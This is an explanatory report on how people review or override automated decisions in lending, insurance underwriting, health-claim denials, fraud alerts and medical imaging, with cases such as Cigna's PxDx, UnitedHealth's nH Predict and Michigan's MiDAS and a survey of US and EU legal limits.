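### Letting lenders adjust a recommendation

In the car-loan experiment, either the software or a person decided. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested letting people change the software's recommendation. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. They used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

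In November 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Staff were told to use it to add their "expertise and private information". Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Customers of the lenders with the slider also had their scores from another credit agency rise by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

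The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that had accounts, the slider made no significant difference to late payments. Staff seem to have had information about the less visible companies that the software lacked. They had recorded a comment about the customer for 18% of the loans that differed most from the recommendation, compared with 6% of the others.

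Discretion increased credit risk among customers with many suppliers, and more of those customers' debts went to collection agencies. But lenders with the slider received more orders. Staff may have taken the extra risk to win sales. If so, a model trained only to predict late payment would wrongly flag their decisions as mistakes.

The control group's lending already differed from the software's recommended limits by about half on average, so the experiment compares more discretion with less rather than testing the software alone. The follow-up was short, and Costello and colleagues had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

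### Which applications to refer

The two experiments are compatible if people help mainly by supplying information that the software lacks. A car loan can be hard to judge because many recorded facts interact, and an equation handles such interactions well. A small company with few public records is hard for software to judge because the data are missing, and a supplier who deals with the company every week may know more.

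In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the records of an online lender to small businesses. The lender's loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. They added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

This suggests referring applications where an underwriter can find out something new, rather than every application with a middling score.

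In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice rather than accept it automatically.

Referral doesn't always help the applicants it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system that flags uncertain predictions for a human lender. If the model is uncertain because it has seen few similar applicants, the lender may know enough to approve a loan that the model would have refused. But the lender can also refuse an applicant whom the model rated as low risk. If lenders do this more often to applicants from one ethnic group, for example, referral adds discrimination.

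### Outcomes that lenders never see

To set a referral band, a lender needs to know what would have happened under other thresholds. But it sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes, as Wei (2020) describes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a system refers 200 applications with similar scores to an underwriter, who approves 100, and 10 of those borrowers default. If the software had approved all 200, the default rate would have been between 5% (if every declined applicant had repaid) and 55% (if none had). The 10% rate among approved borrowers is probably too low for the whole group, because the underwriter may have declined people for good reasons that aren't in the data.

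Lenders can therefore use data on approved loans to check whether a stricter threshold would have avoided losses, but not to work out what a looser one would have cost. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair credit models are for all applicants. The car-loan experiment has the same gap, because random assignment makes the comparison between the two sets of loans fair, but nobody knows how many applicants who would have repaid were turned away by each method.

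Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes of declined applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the approved loans or extrapolate from them. These methods work if declined and approved applicants with the same recorded data carry the same risk, but may fail if the underwriter saw information that wasn't recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in that case the data generally give only a range of possible results.

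*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops another method, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to a strict and a lenient underwriter. Out of every 100 applicants, the strict one approves 50, of whom 4 default, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 9 default. If the lenient underwriter approves everyone the strict one would, then 5 of the 20 additional borrowers default, or 25%. That is the break-even rate in the earlier example, so the lender should be no more lenient than the lenient underwriter. The method can't estimate the default rate among applicants whom both would decline.

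The most direct solution is to approve a few applicants at random from those the system would decline, but this is expensive. In the earlier example, each loan to an applicant with a 40% risk of default would lose $1,200 on average.

### Life insurance without medical tests

Life insurers traditionally ask for blood and urine samples and a medical examination. Under accelerated underwriting, they skip these for applicants who look healthy based on other evidence, such as prescription and driving records. According to Insurance Business' *AU gains momentum as insurers tackle mortality and efficiency*, this cuts the average time to a decision from 23 days to 5.

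An underwriter may still review an application when the insurer skips the tests. In a 2024 survey of US insurers by the reinsurer Gen Re, described in the same article, 57% of applications were eligible for accelerated underwriting. The table shows what happened to the eligible ones.

| Outcome | Software alone (17% of eligible applications) | With underwriter review (83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 83% | 43% |
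| Declined | 9% | 8% |
| Returned for full underwriting | None reported | 39% |
| Incomplete or needing more checks | 8% | 10% |

Software alone therefore handled only about 10% of all applications. Later figures are similar. Gen Re's *U.S. Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey Summary* reports that 12% of applications processed in 2024 were eligible for a fully automated decision, 47% were eligible for accelerated underwriting with some human involvement, and 41% went through the traditional process.

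Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, which covers 27 US insurers, reports that they accelerated an average of 11% of applications with no human review. The insurers expected software alone to underwrite 49% of their business by 2030, but the overall share of accelerated applications had barely changed since 2020. This may be because insurers now use more medical data, which reveals more conditions that disqualify applicants from skipping the tests.

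Rates can be much higher elsewhere. FF News reports that one UK platform had a straight-through rate of 62% for income protection applications. This insurance pays out if illness stops someone working. Insurers define straight-through processing differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Random holdouts and mortality slippage

Without the tests, an insurer will accept some people it would otherwise have charged more or declined. Mortality slippage is the resulting increase in expected deaths. A slippage of 10% means expected mortality among the accelerated policyholders is 10% higher than it would have been under full underwriting.

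Claims data would take many years to show whether the automated decisions are accurate, so insurers use random holdouts. They randomly select some applicants who qualify to skip medical tests, put them through full underwriting anyway, and compare the result with the automated decision.

Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 holdouts whom the accelerated process had placed in its best risk class. The tests confirm that class for 900 of them. Another 80 belong in a class with 1.5 times the best class's mortality. The insurer would have declined the other 20, whose mortality it assumes to be 4 times the best class's. Average mortality relative to the best class is (900 × 1 + 80 × 1.5 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.10, a slippage of 10%. The 20 missed declines account for 60% of that slippage.

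If the declined applicants' mortality were 6 times as high instead of 4 times, slippage would be 14%. The mortality multiple is hard to check because an insurer pays no claims on people it declined. Holdouts show how full underwriting would have classified people, but not how long they will live. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, conclude that missed declines usually contribute most to slippage, and that different reasonable assumptions can give very different estimates.

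In *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), Seeman and Herzog of Munich Re analysed audits of more than 33,000 people across 30 programmes for the Society of Actuaries. After the audits, 81% of cases stayed in the same risk class. They estimated slippage at 12% from random holdouts and 15% from audits done after the policy began, which usually rely on doctors' records.

Doctors' records can reveal past illnesses that blood tests miss, while laboratory tests are better at finding undisclosed smokers. Across both methods, 40% of tobacco users had not disclosed their tobacco use. About 10% of applicants selected as holdouts withdraw, and if those with something to hide are more likely to withdraw, slippage among the remaining holdouts will look too low. Applicants may also answer more honestly when they know they might be tested.

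Holdouts measure a programme but protect it only slightly, because most applicants are never selected. In a survey summarised by Gen Re (2024), 63% of insurers used them. Munich Re says some resistance to holdouts comes from longer waits and complaints from advisers. It also warns that insurers sometimes treat holdouts as a second check on individual applicants without using the results to improve their rules.

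Some slippage can be worth accepting. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years. Placing him in the best non-smoking class instead of the standard one adds $69 to the present value of expected claims. If the insurer would have sold the policy anyway, skipping tests pays only if the average saving per applicant exceeds the average cost of such errors. If the faster process brings in new customers, the profit on their policies also offsets the cost of errors.

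### What underwriters want from newer AI

A 2026 survey covered in Insurance Business' *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* asked underwriters how they would ideally work with AI in three years. They wanted AI to assemble data, sort applications and draft documents, while they handled complex risks and made the final decision. Fifty-three percent wanted AI either excluded from coaching junior staff or available for it only on request.

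The car-loan experiment is a reason to test these preferences before designing a workflow around them, because its human underwriters fell furthest behind a simple equation on complex loans. An insurer or lender could test them by randomly assigning some complex applications to the software alone, an underwriter alone, or an underwriter with the software's advice.

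## Automated decisions on insurance claims and fraud alerts

Insurers usually let software pay simple claims automatically, and people handle the claims that look doubtful or that the insurer may refuse. An insurer can often recover a wrong payment, but a wrong refusal can leave a patient with a large bill or without care. Many laws also require a clinician to sign refusals made on medical grounds.

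Wrong payments still do harm. Many large US employers cover their staff's medical costs themselves and pay an insurer only to process the claims. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) describes a suit by six such employers over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees. An insurer may check payments less carefully when the money belongs to another company.

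### The route of a health claim

A doctor's office bills the insurer electronically, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks that the patient was insured on the day of the procedure, that nobody has already billed for it and that the plan covers it. If the claim passes every check, the software calculates the price and pays. If a document is missing, the claim goes to a claims examiner. If the question is medical, such as whether the patient needed the procedure, the claim goes to a nurse or doctor, who may ask for the patient's records.

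According to the US Government Accountability Office, staff check medical records before payment for fewer than 1% of claims in traditional Medicare. Clerks handle some of the other claims, so fewer than 99% are processed fully automatically.

Some treatments need the insurer's advance approval, known as prior authorization. In June 2025 the trade body AHIP announced that US insurers would aim to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, provided the request was complete. The insurers also said medical professionals would continue to review every request refused on clinical grounds. The value of that safeguard depends on how the professionals handle those cases.

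### Cigna's PxDx

The American insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review claims for certain tests and procedures. For each one, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify it. If the diagnosis on the claim is on the list, the software approves payment. Otherwise the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who can refuse it as medically unnecessary.

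In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported on internal Cigna records for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Doctors using Cigna's PxDx system could refuse a claim without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

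Cigna's doctors normally had more time for other decisions. Its internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, 200 times as long, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of the doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It said the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. In a separate statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that doctors in Cigna's network should not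 bill patients for refused claims.

The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that a doctor receives at most 50 claims at a time for "individual review". This limit is compatible with the reported speed, since a doctor who spent one minute on a batch of 50 would average 1.2 seconds per claim.

Cigna's percentages are also consistent with 300,000 refusals if the system handled about 5 million claims in the two months and doctors refused all of the remaining 6%. But none of these figures shows how often the doctors overruled the software. If they almost never did, their review was nominal, meaning that they formally made the decisions but had no real part in them.

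A quick refusal can be correct. If a plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses and the claim is correctly coded for a diagnosis not on the list, the reviewing doctor has little to decide. But the treating doctor's office may have entered the wrong code, or the patient's file may contain a second diagnosis that justifies the test. A reviewing doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice either problem, so the patient or the treating doctor's office has to resubmit the claim or appeal.

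### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar past patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, tells the story of the lead plaintiff in a suit over the software, Gene Lokken. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

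The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made such decisions in place of doctors. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states instead that only doctors can end coverage. By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the nursing facility, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who examines it individually without relying on nH Predict.

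The memorandum also says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing each patient's need for care. The software could therefore affect the number of refusals even if no doctor sees its output. Suppose a patient will need 24 days of care. If the coordinator reviews the case on day 17, a doctor might wrongly end coverage a week early, which couldn't happen if the review were on day 24.

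Staff targets could make this effect stronger. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which cited internal documents setting a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, or less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. A coordinator with that goal would have a reason to refer patients to a doctor as soon as the projected days ran out. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

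A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). That comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that came with naviHealth, including its staff and procedures.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

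In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the design of nH Predict and the incentives of the staff who used it, but not the source code.

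At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that customers overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The parties were still preparing their arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

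In the Cigna case, a federal judge in California let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed in 2025 (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs seek class-action status by 29 October. The court scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

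Texas's attorney general is investigating whether UnitedHealth broke state consumer law, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*.

### Reversed appeals and the error rate

News reports and posts about nH Predict often say it has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. The complaint also alleges, according to Potter, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have shown about 0.18% of all refusals to be wrong. The share that are actually wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%, because nobody has reviewed the refusals that patients didn't appeal.

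Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of appealed denials that are reversed probably overstates the share of all denials that are wrong. But illness, age and complicated forms also stop some people with strong cases from appealing. Lenders have a similar problem because they see repayment only on the loans they approved.

When more patients appeal, the results give a narrower range for the share of all refusals that would be overturned on review. Potter cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. On these figures, at least 9.6% of all refusals were overturned. Some may have been overturned because documents arrived late, rather than because the first decision was a mistake.

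### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud without any human decision. It introduced the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS followed fixed rules written by people, rather than a model learned from data.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Failing to reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

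One of the rules spread a worker's income evenly over a three-month period. In an invented example, someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks. The rule spreads the income over all 13 weeks, at about $462 a week, so the reports for those seven weeks look false.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018).

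| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. The error rate was much lower with human involvement, but the agency didn't assign cases to the two routes at random, so staff may have received cases with better evidence. Their 44% error rate still shows that human involvement alone was a poor safeguard. Staff who start from a false discrepancy can easily confirm it unless they contact the employer or the claimant.

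The errors didn't depend on machine learning. A simple rule can do as much damage as a poor model if a discrepancy automatically leads to an accusation and a failure to respond counts as an admission. So Cigna's statement that PxDx contains no AI doesn't settle whether its doctors' review was adequate.

### Staff who overrode wrong scores

Human review worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

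A technical fault sometimes caused the software to calculate the score from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, comparing the scores workers had seen with correctly recalculated ones. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

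The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. The fault affected neither source, so unlike a doctor who sees only that two codes don't match, they had independent evidence when a score was too high or too low.

The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the correctly calculated score, but even a correct score can misjudge a family. The workers also followed some of the wrong scores. The study shows that people can catch faulty inputs when they have the information and authority to do so, but not that they would catch every kind of model error.

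An insurer could test its reviewers by adding known payable claims to the queue of doubtful ones. If it added 60 and a doctor refused them all, the doctor's true rate of catching wrong refusals would probably be below 5%. Counting how often doctors overrule the software is less informative, because a low count could also mean that the software is usually right.

### Evidence from courts, audits and the press

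Lawsuits can force a company to describe its workflow under oath, and the numbers of coordinators and doctors at naviHealth come from such a description. But courts decide only the legal question before them. The Minnesota court has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept a contractual promise, so it could rule for either side without deciding whether any patient needed more care. Much of the evidence may also stay private, including most of the nearly 2.1 million pages Cigna has given the plaintiffs.

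Patients often can't tell which process refused their claim, so they may wrongly suspect automation or never learn that it affected them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge in the Cigna case found that three of the original plaintiffs had no standing to allege that PxDx had refused their claims.

Journalists can obtain records that a company would not publish, such as Cigna's spreadsheets showing the time spent on each case. Sources usually leak records because they object to a practice, so the stories reveal little about systems that work well. Journalists also rarely have the medical files needed to check whether a refusal was correct.

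An audit that re-examines every decision, as Michigan's did, can give an actual error rate, but it doesn't show how people alone would have decided the same cases. So the evidence on PxDx, nH Predict and MiDAS can't show whether people and software together made better decisions than people alone would have. An insurer could test this by sending a random sample of doubtful claims to doctors who have the full file and don't know the software's result.

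### Fraud alerts and false positives

When someone pays by card, the bank's software scores the payment for fraud in a fraction of a second. It approves most payments. It may block a very suspicious one and text the customer to ask whether it is genuine. Other suspicious payments create an alert for an analyst, who looks at the customer's usual spending and may call before deciding whether to block the card. Unlike a health insurer, the bank often lets software decide against the customer without human review, because speed matters and the customer can usually reverse a mistaken block within minutes.

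Most alerts are false because fraud is rare. In an invented example, a bank processes a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 800 of the fraudulent payments and 4,995 (0.5%) of the genuine ones, so 86% of its 5,795 alerts are false. Statisticians would call the 0.5% the false-positive rate, but banks often use the term for the 86%, so a comparison between two products has to use the same definition for both.

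At 10 minutes per alert, the bank would need 966 hours of analysts' time. The next table divides the alerts by score.

| Score | Alerts | Frauds among them | Hours of review | Hours per fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 600 | 167 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 170 | 333 | 2 |
| Low | 2,795 | 30 | 466 | 15.5 |

If the bank automatically closes the low-score alerts, it saves almost half the work and misses 30 of the 800 flagged frauds. At $40 an hour, reviewing these alerts costs about $620 per fraud found, so closing them saves money if the average fraud among them would cost less than that.

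The bank can prioritize alerts better by also considering the payment amount. A payment of $20,000 with a 1% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $200, compared with $30 for a $50 payment with a 60% chance. An analyst with time for only one alert should look at the larger payment, even though it is much less likely to be fraudulent.

Banks must also look for money laundering, and those alerts are even less productive. The Bank Policy Institute, a US trade body, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. The previous year, the banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can lead to the same report, so the share of alerts that contribute to a report may be somewhat higher. But a report only records a suspicion, and at the median bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4% of its reports.

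Automatically closing alerts is riskier for money laundering than for card fraud. A cardholder who notices a stolen payment will usually complain, so the bank learns that it closed an alert wrongly, but nobody complains about successful money laundering. A bank that automatically closes low-score money-laundering alerts therefore needs analysts to investigate a random sample of them, much as a hospital might audit the X-rays that AI has cleared.

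### FiFAR and the choice of analyst

Analysts differ in skill, so a bank also has to decide which analyst gets each alert. Methods that learn to defer need records of many analysts' decisions, which banks rarely publish. *FiFAR* (2023), the Financial Fraud Alert Review Dataset, instead provides synthetic bank-account fraud data and the predictions of 50 simulated analysts, who have different biases and rely on different features of a case. The researchers used it to compare deferral methods, including one that accounts for how many alerts each analyst can handle, in 300 scenarios.

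Such limits change who should get a case. Suppose two analysts each have time for one alert. On alert 1, Ana has a 10% chance of error and Ben 15%. On alert 2, Ana's chance is still 10%, but Ben's is 40%. A system that gives each alert in turn to the best available analyst sends alert 1 to Ana and leaves alert 2 for Ben, for an expected 0.50 errors. Swapping the assignments lowers this to 0.25, because Ana's advantage over Ben is 30 percentage points on alert 2 and only 5 on alert 1.

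Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested a method for assigning fraud alerts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. The method estimates each analyst's chance of error on each alert, then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding anyone's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Simulated analysts make it cheap to test hundreds of scenarios, but they don't get tired, learn from mistakes or become careless after reviewing mostly false alerts. Their errors follow patterns that the researchers chose, and a deferral method may learn these more easily than the patterns in real people's errors. A bank could check whether the method works with real analysts by using it to assign some alerts, assigning others at random, and comparing the losses.

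## Legal limits on decisions made without a professional

The law rules out some workflows however well they perform. As of December 2026, an American clinic may let software screen patients for diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the photographs, but a doctor has to read every mammogram. A Californian health insurer may let software approve a treatment but not refuse it as medically unnecessary. These limits come from separate laws on medical devices, radiation, personal data, insurance and credit.

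### US device categories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Most such products reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company must also state the product's intended use, which determines its category.

| Category | Federal rule | What the software may do | What stays with the clinician |
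|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 21 CFR 892.2070 | Mark suspicious areas | The review of the image and the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | 21 CFR 892.2060 | Describe how suspicious a lesion is | The diagnosis and decisions about care |
| Detection and diagnosis | 21 CFR 892.2090 | Both of the above | A complete review of the image |
| Triage | 21 CFR 892.2080 | Alert clinicians to urgent images | The reading of every image |
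| Retinal diagnosis | 21 CFR 886.1100 | Give a screening result | Advice to the patient and follow-up |

The intended use of diagnostic software largely determines the workflow. The eCFR rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the company to show that readers perform better when they use the software as instructed, and to describe the intended reading protocol on the label. A company that tested its software only as a second reader would therefore need new evidence to sell it for concurrent reading.

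The company must also report how the software performs alone, but radiologists using it don't have to outperform the software. An arrangement that does better than the radiologist alone but worse than the software alone can therefore meet this requirement, although complementarity means doing better than both.

Triage software has tighter limits. Under the rule, as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and may not mark a location on the image. Under the FDA's product description, it also may not provide any other information from the image analysis. An American company that wanted to copy the Swedish MASAI workflow, in which the AI sorted and marked mammograms, would need clearance for the marks as well.

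A triage tool can be unsafe if it is used to decide which images no one reads. FDA records on the website of the consultancy Innolitics describe a tool that flags about 6.4% of screening mammograms and catches 84.4% of cancers. If a practice stopped reading the unflagged images, it would miss the other 15.6%. In the German PRAIM study, by contrast, the mammograms that Vara's software tagged as normal contained about 1% to 2% of the cancers.

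Doctors may generally use a device in ways its label doesn't cover, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 limits this freedom by requiring a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and FDA regulations require the written report to name that physician. The Act requires only one physician, so an American practice can use AI as a concurrent or extra reader but can't let it clear mammograms alone. FDA authorisation of a product that clears mammograms alone wouldn't remove this requirement, because Congress put it in the Act itself.

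The FDA's regulations also require these physicians to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. If Congress allowed software to close examinations without a radiologist, and the software closed 57% of them, as PRAIM's tags would have done, a radiologist who now reads 2,000 in two years would read about 870 and fall below the minimum.

### The authorisation of IDx-DR

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the diabetic eye test, in April 2018 through its "De Novo" route for new types of device. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

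Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The device's manufacturer enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where staff with no experience of photographing eyes received four hours of training. The study's minimum targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR exceeded both, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

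The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The software doesn't screen for other eye diseases. If it can't produce a result, staff must test the patient again or refer them to an eye specialist. The company also had to specify in advance how large a change to the software would require a new FDA review.

The decision created a category that later products could join through the ordinary 510(k) process. AEYE-DS, for example, received clearance in November 2022, according to Innolitics. The four radiology categories have no equivalent. Even Aidoc's First Read, a newer tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, keeps "radiologist oversight and final approval", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. The breakthrough designation does not permit Aidoc to sell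 the product.

### Proposals to change the US rules

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage products from 510(k) review. The FDA announced the petition that December in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025). The exemption would have let companies that already had a clearance launch further products without a new one, provided they monitored those products after sale and met transparency and training requirements. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that regulation, rather than technology, explains why AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US.

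The radiology society RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, and that developers had trained most imaging models on past data alone. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its concerns included false results, variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA also objected to manufacturers deciding for themselves how to control a device's risks. The exemption would have removed a review of the software, but a clinician would still have had to read the images.

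The discussion paper on generative AI devices that the FDA (2026) issued on 18 August changes no rules, but it may lead to a broader change. Under its approach, the FDA would assess a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments with competing advice. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the US, the states license doctors.

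### What a European certificate permits

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Diagnostic software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb instead if a decision based on its output could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For these three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence before the company can apply the CE mark and sell the product across the EU.

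Permission for software to work alone comes from the intended purpose that the notified body assessed, not from class IIb. Constantin points out that Vara's earlier products, which assist radiologists, took the same class IIb route as its new autonomous one. A hospital that used Vara's software to close the cases of women with symptoms would be outside the assessed purpose, even though the class would be the same.

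The certificate also doesn't require or entitle a screening programme to stop reading mammograms. Some of Vara's customers work under national guidelines that bar autonomous triage. German screening rules, for example, have long required two doctors to read each mammogram independently.

Radiation law also limits what software can do alone with X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. Directive 2013/59/Euratom makes a medical practitioner responsible for each patient's exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the result. Software can't be the practitioner, but countries may differ on whether a doctor could meet this duty by approving a protocol under which software reports the normal cases. In the UK, the employer must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. These rules don't apply to retinal photographs or MRI scans, which use no X-rays, so a country could have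 stricter rules for a mammogram than for an equally important MRI scan.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions in any sector. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

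A loan refusal made without human review is a clear example of a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender might try to avoid the article by buying a score from another company and having an employee make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this approach on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it had just supplied a figure and that the lender had made the decision.

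The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data affected the result, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough.

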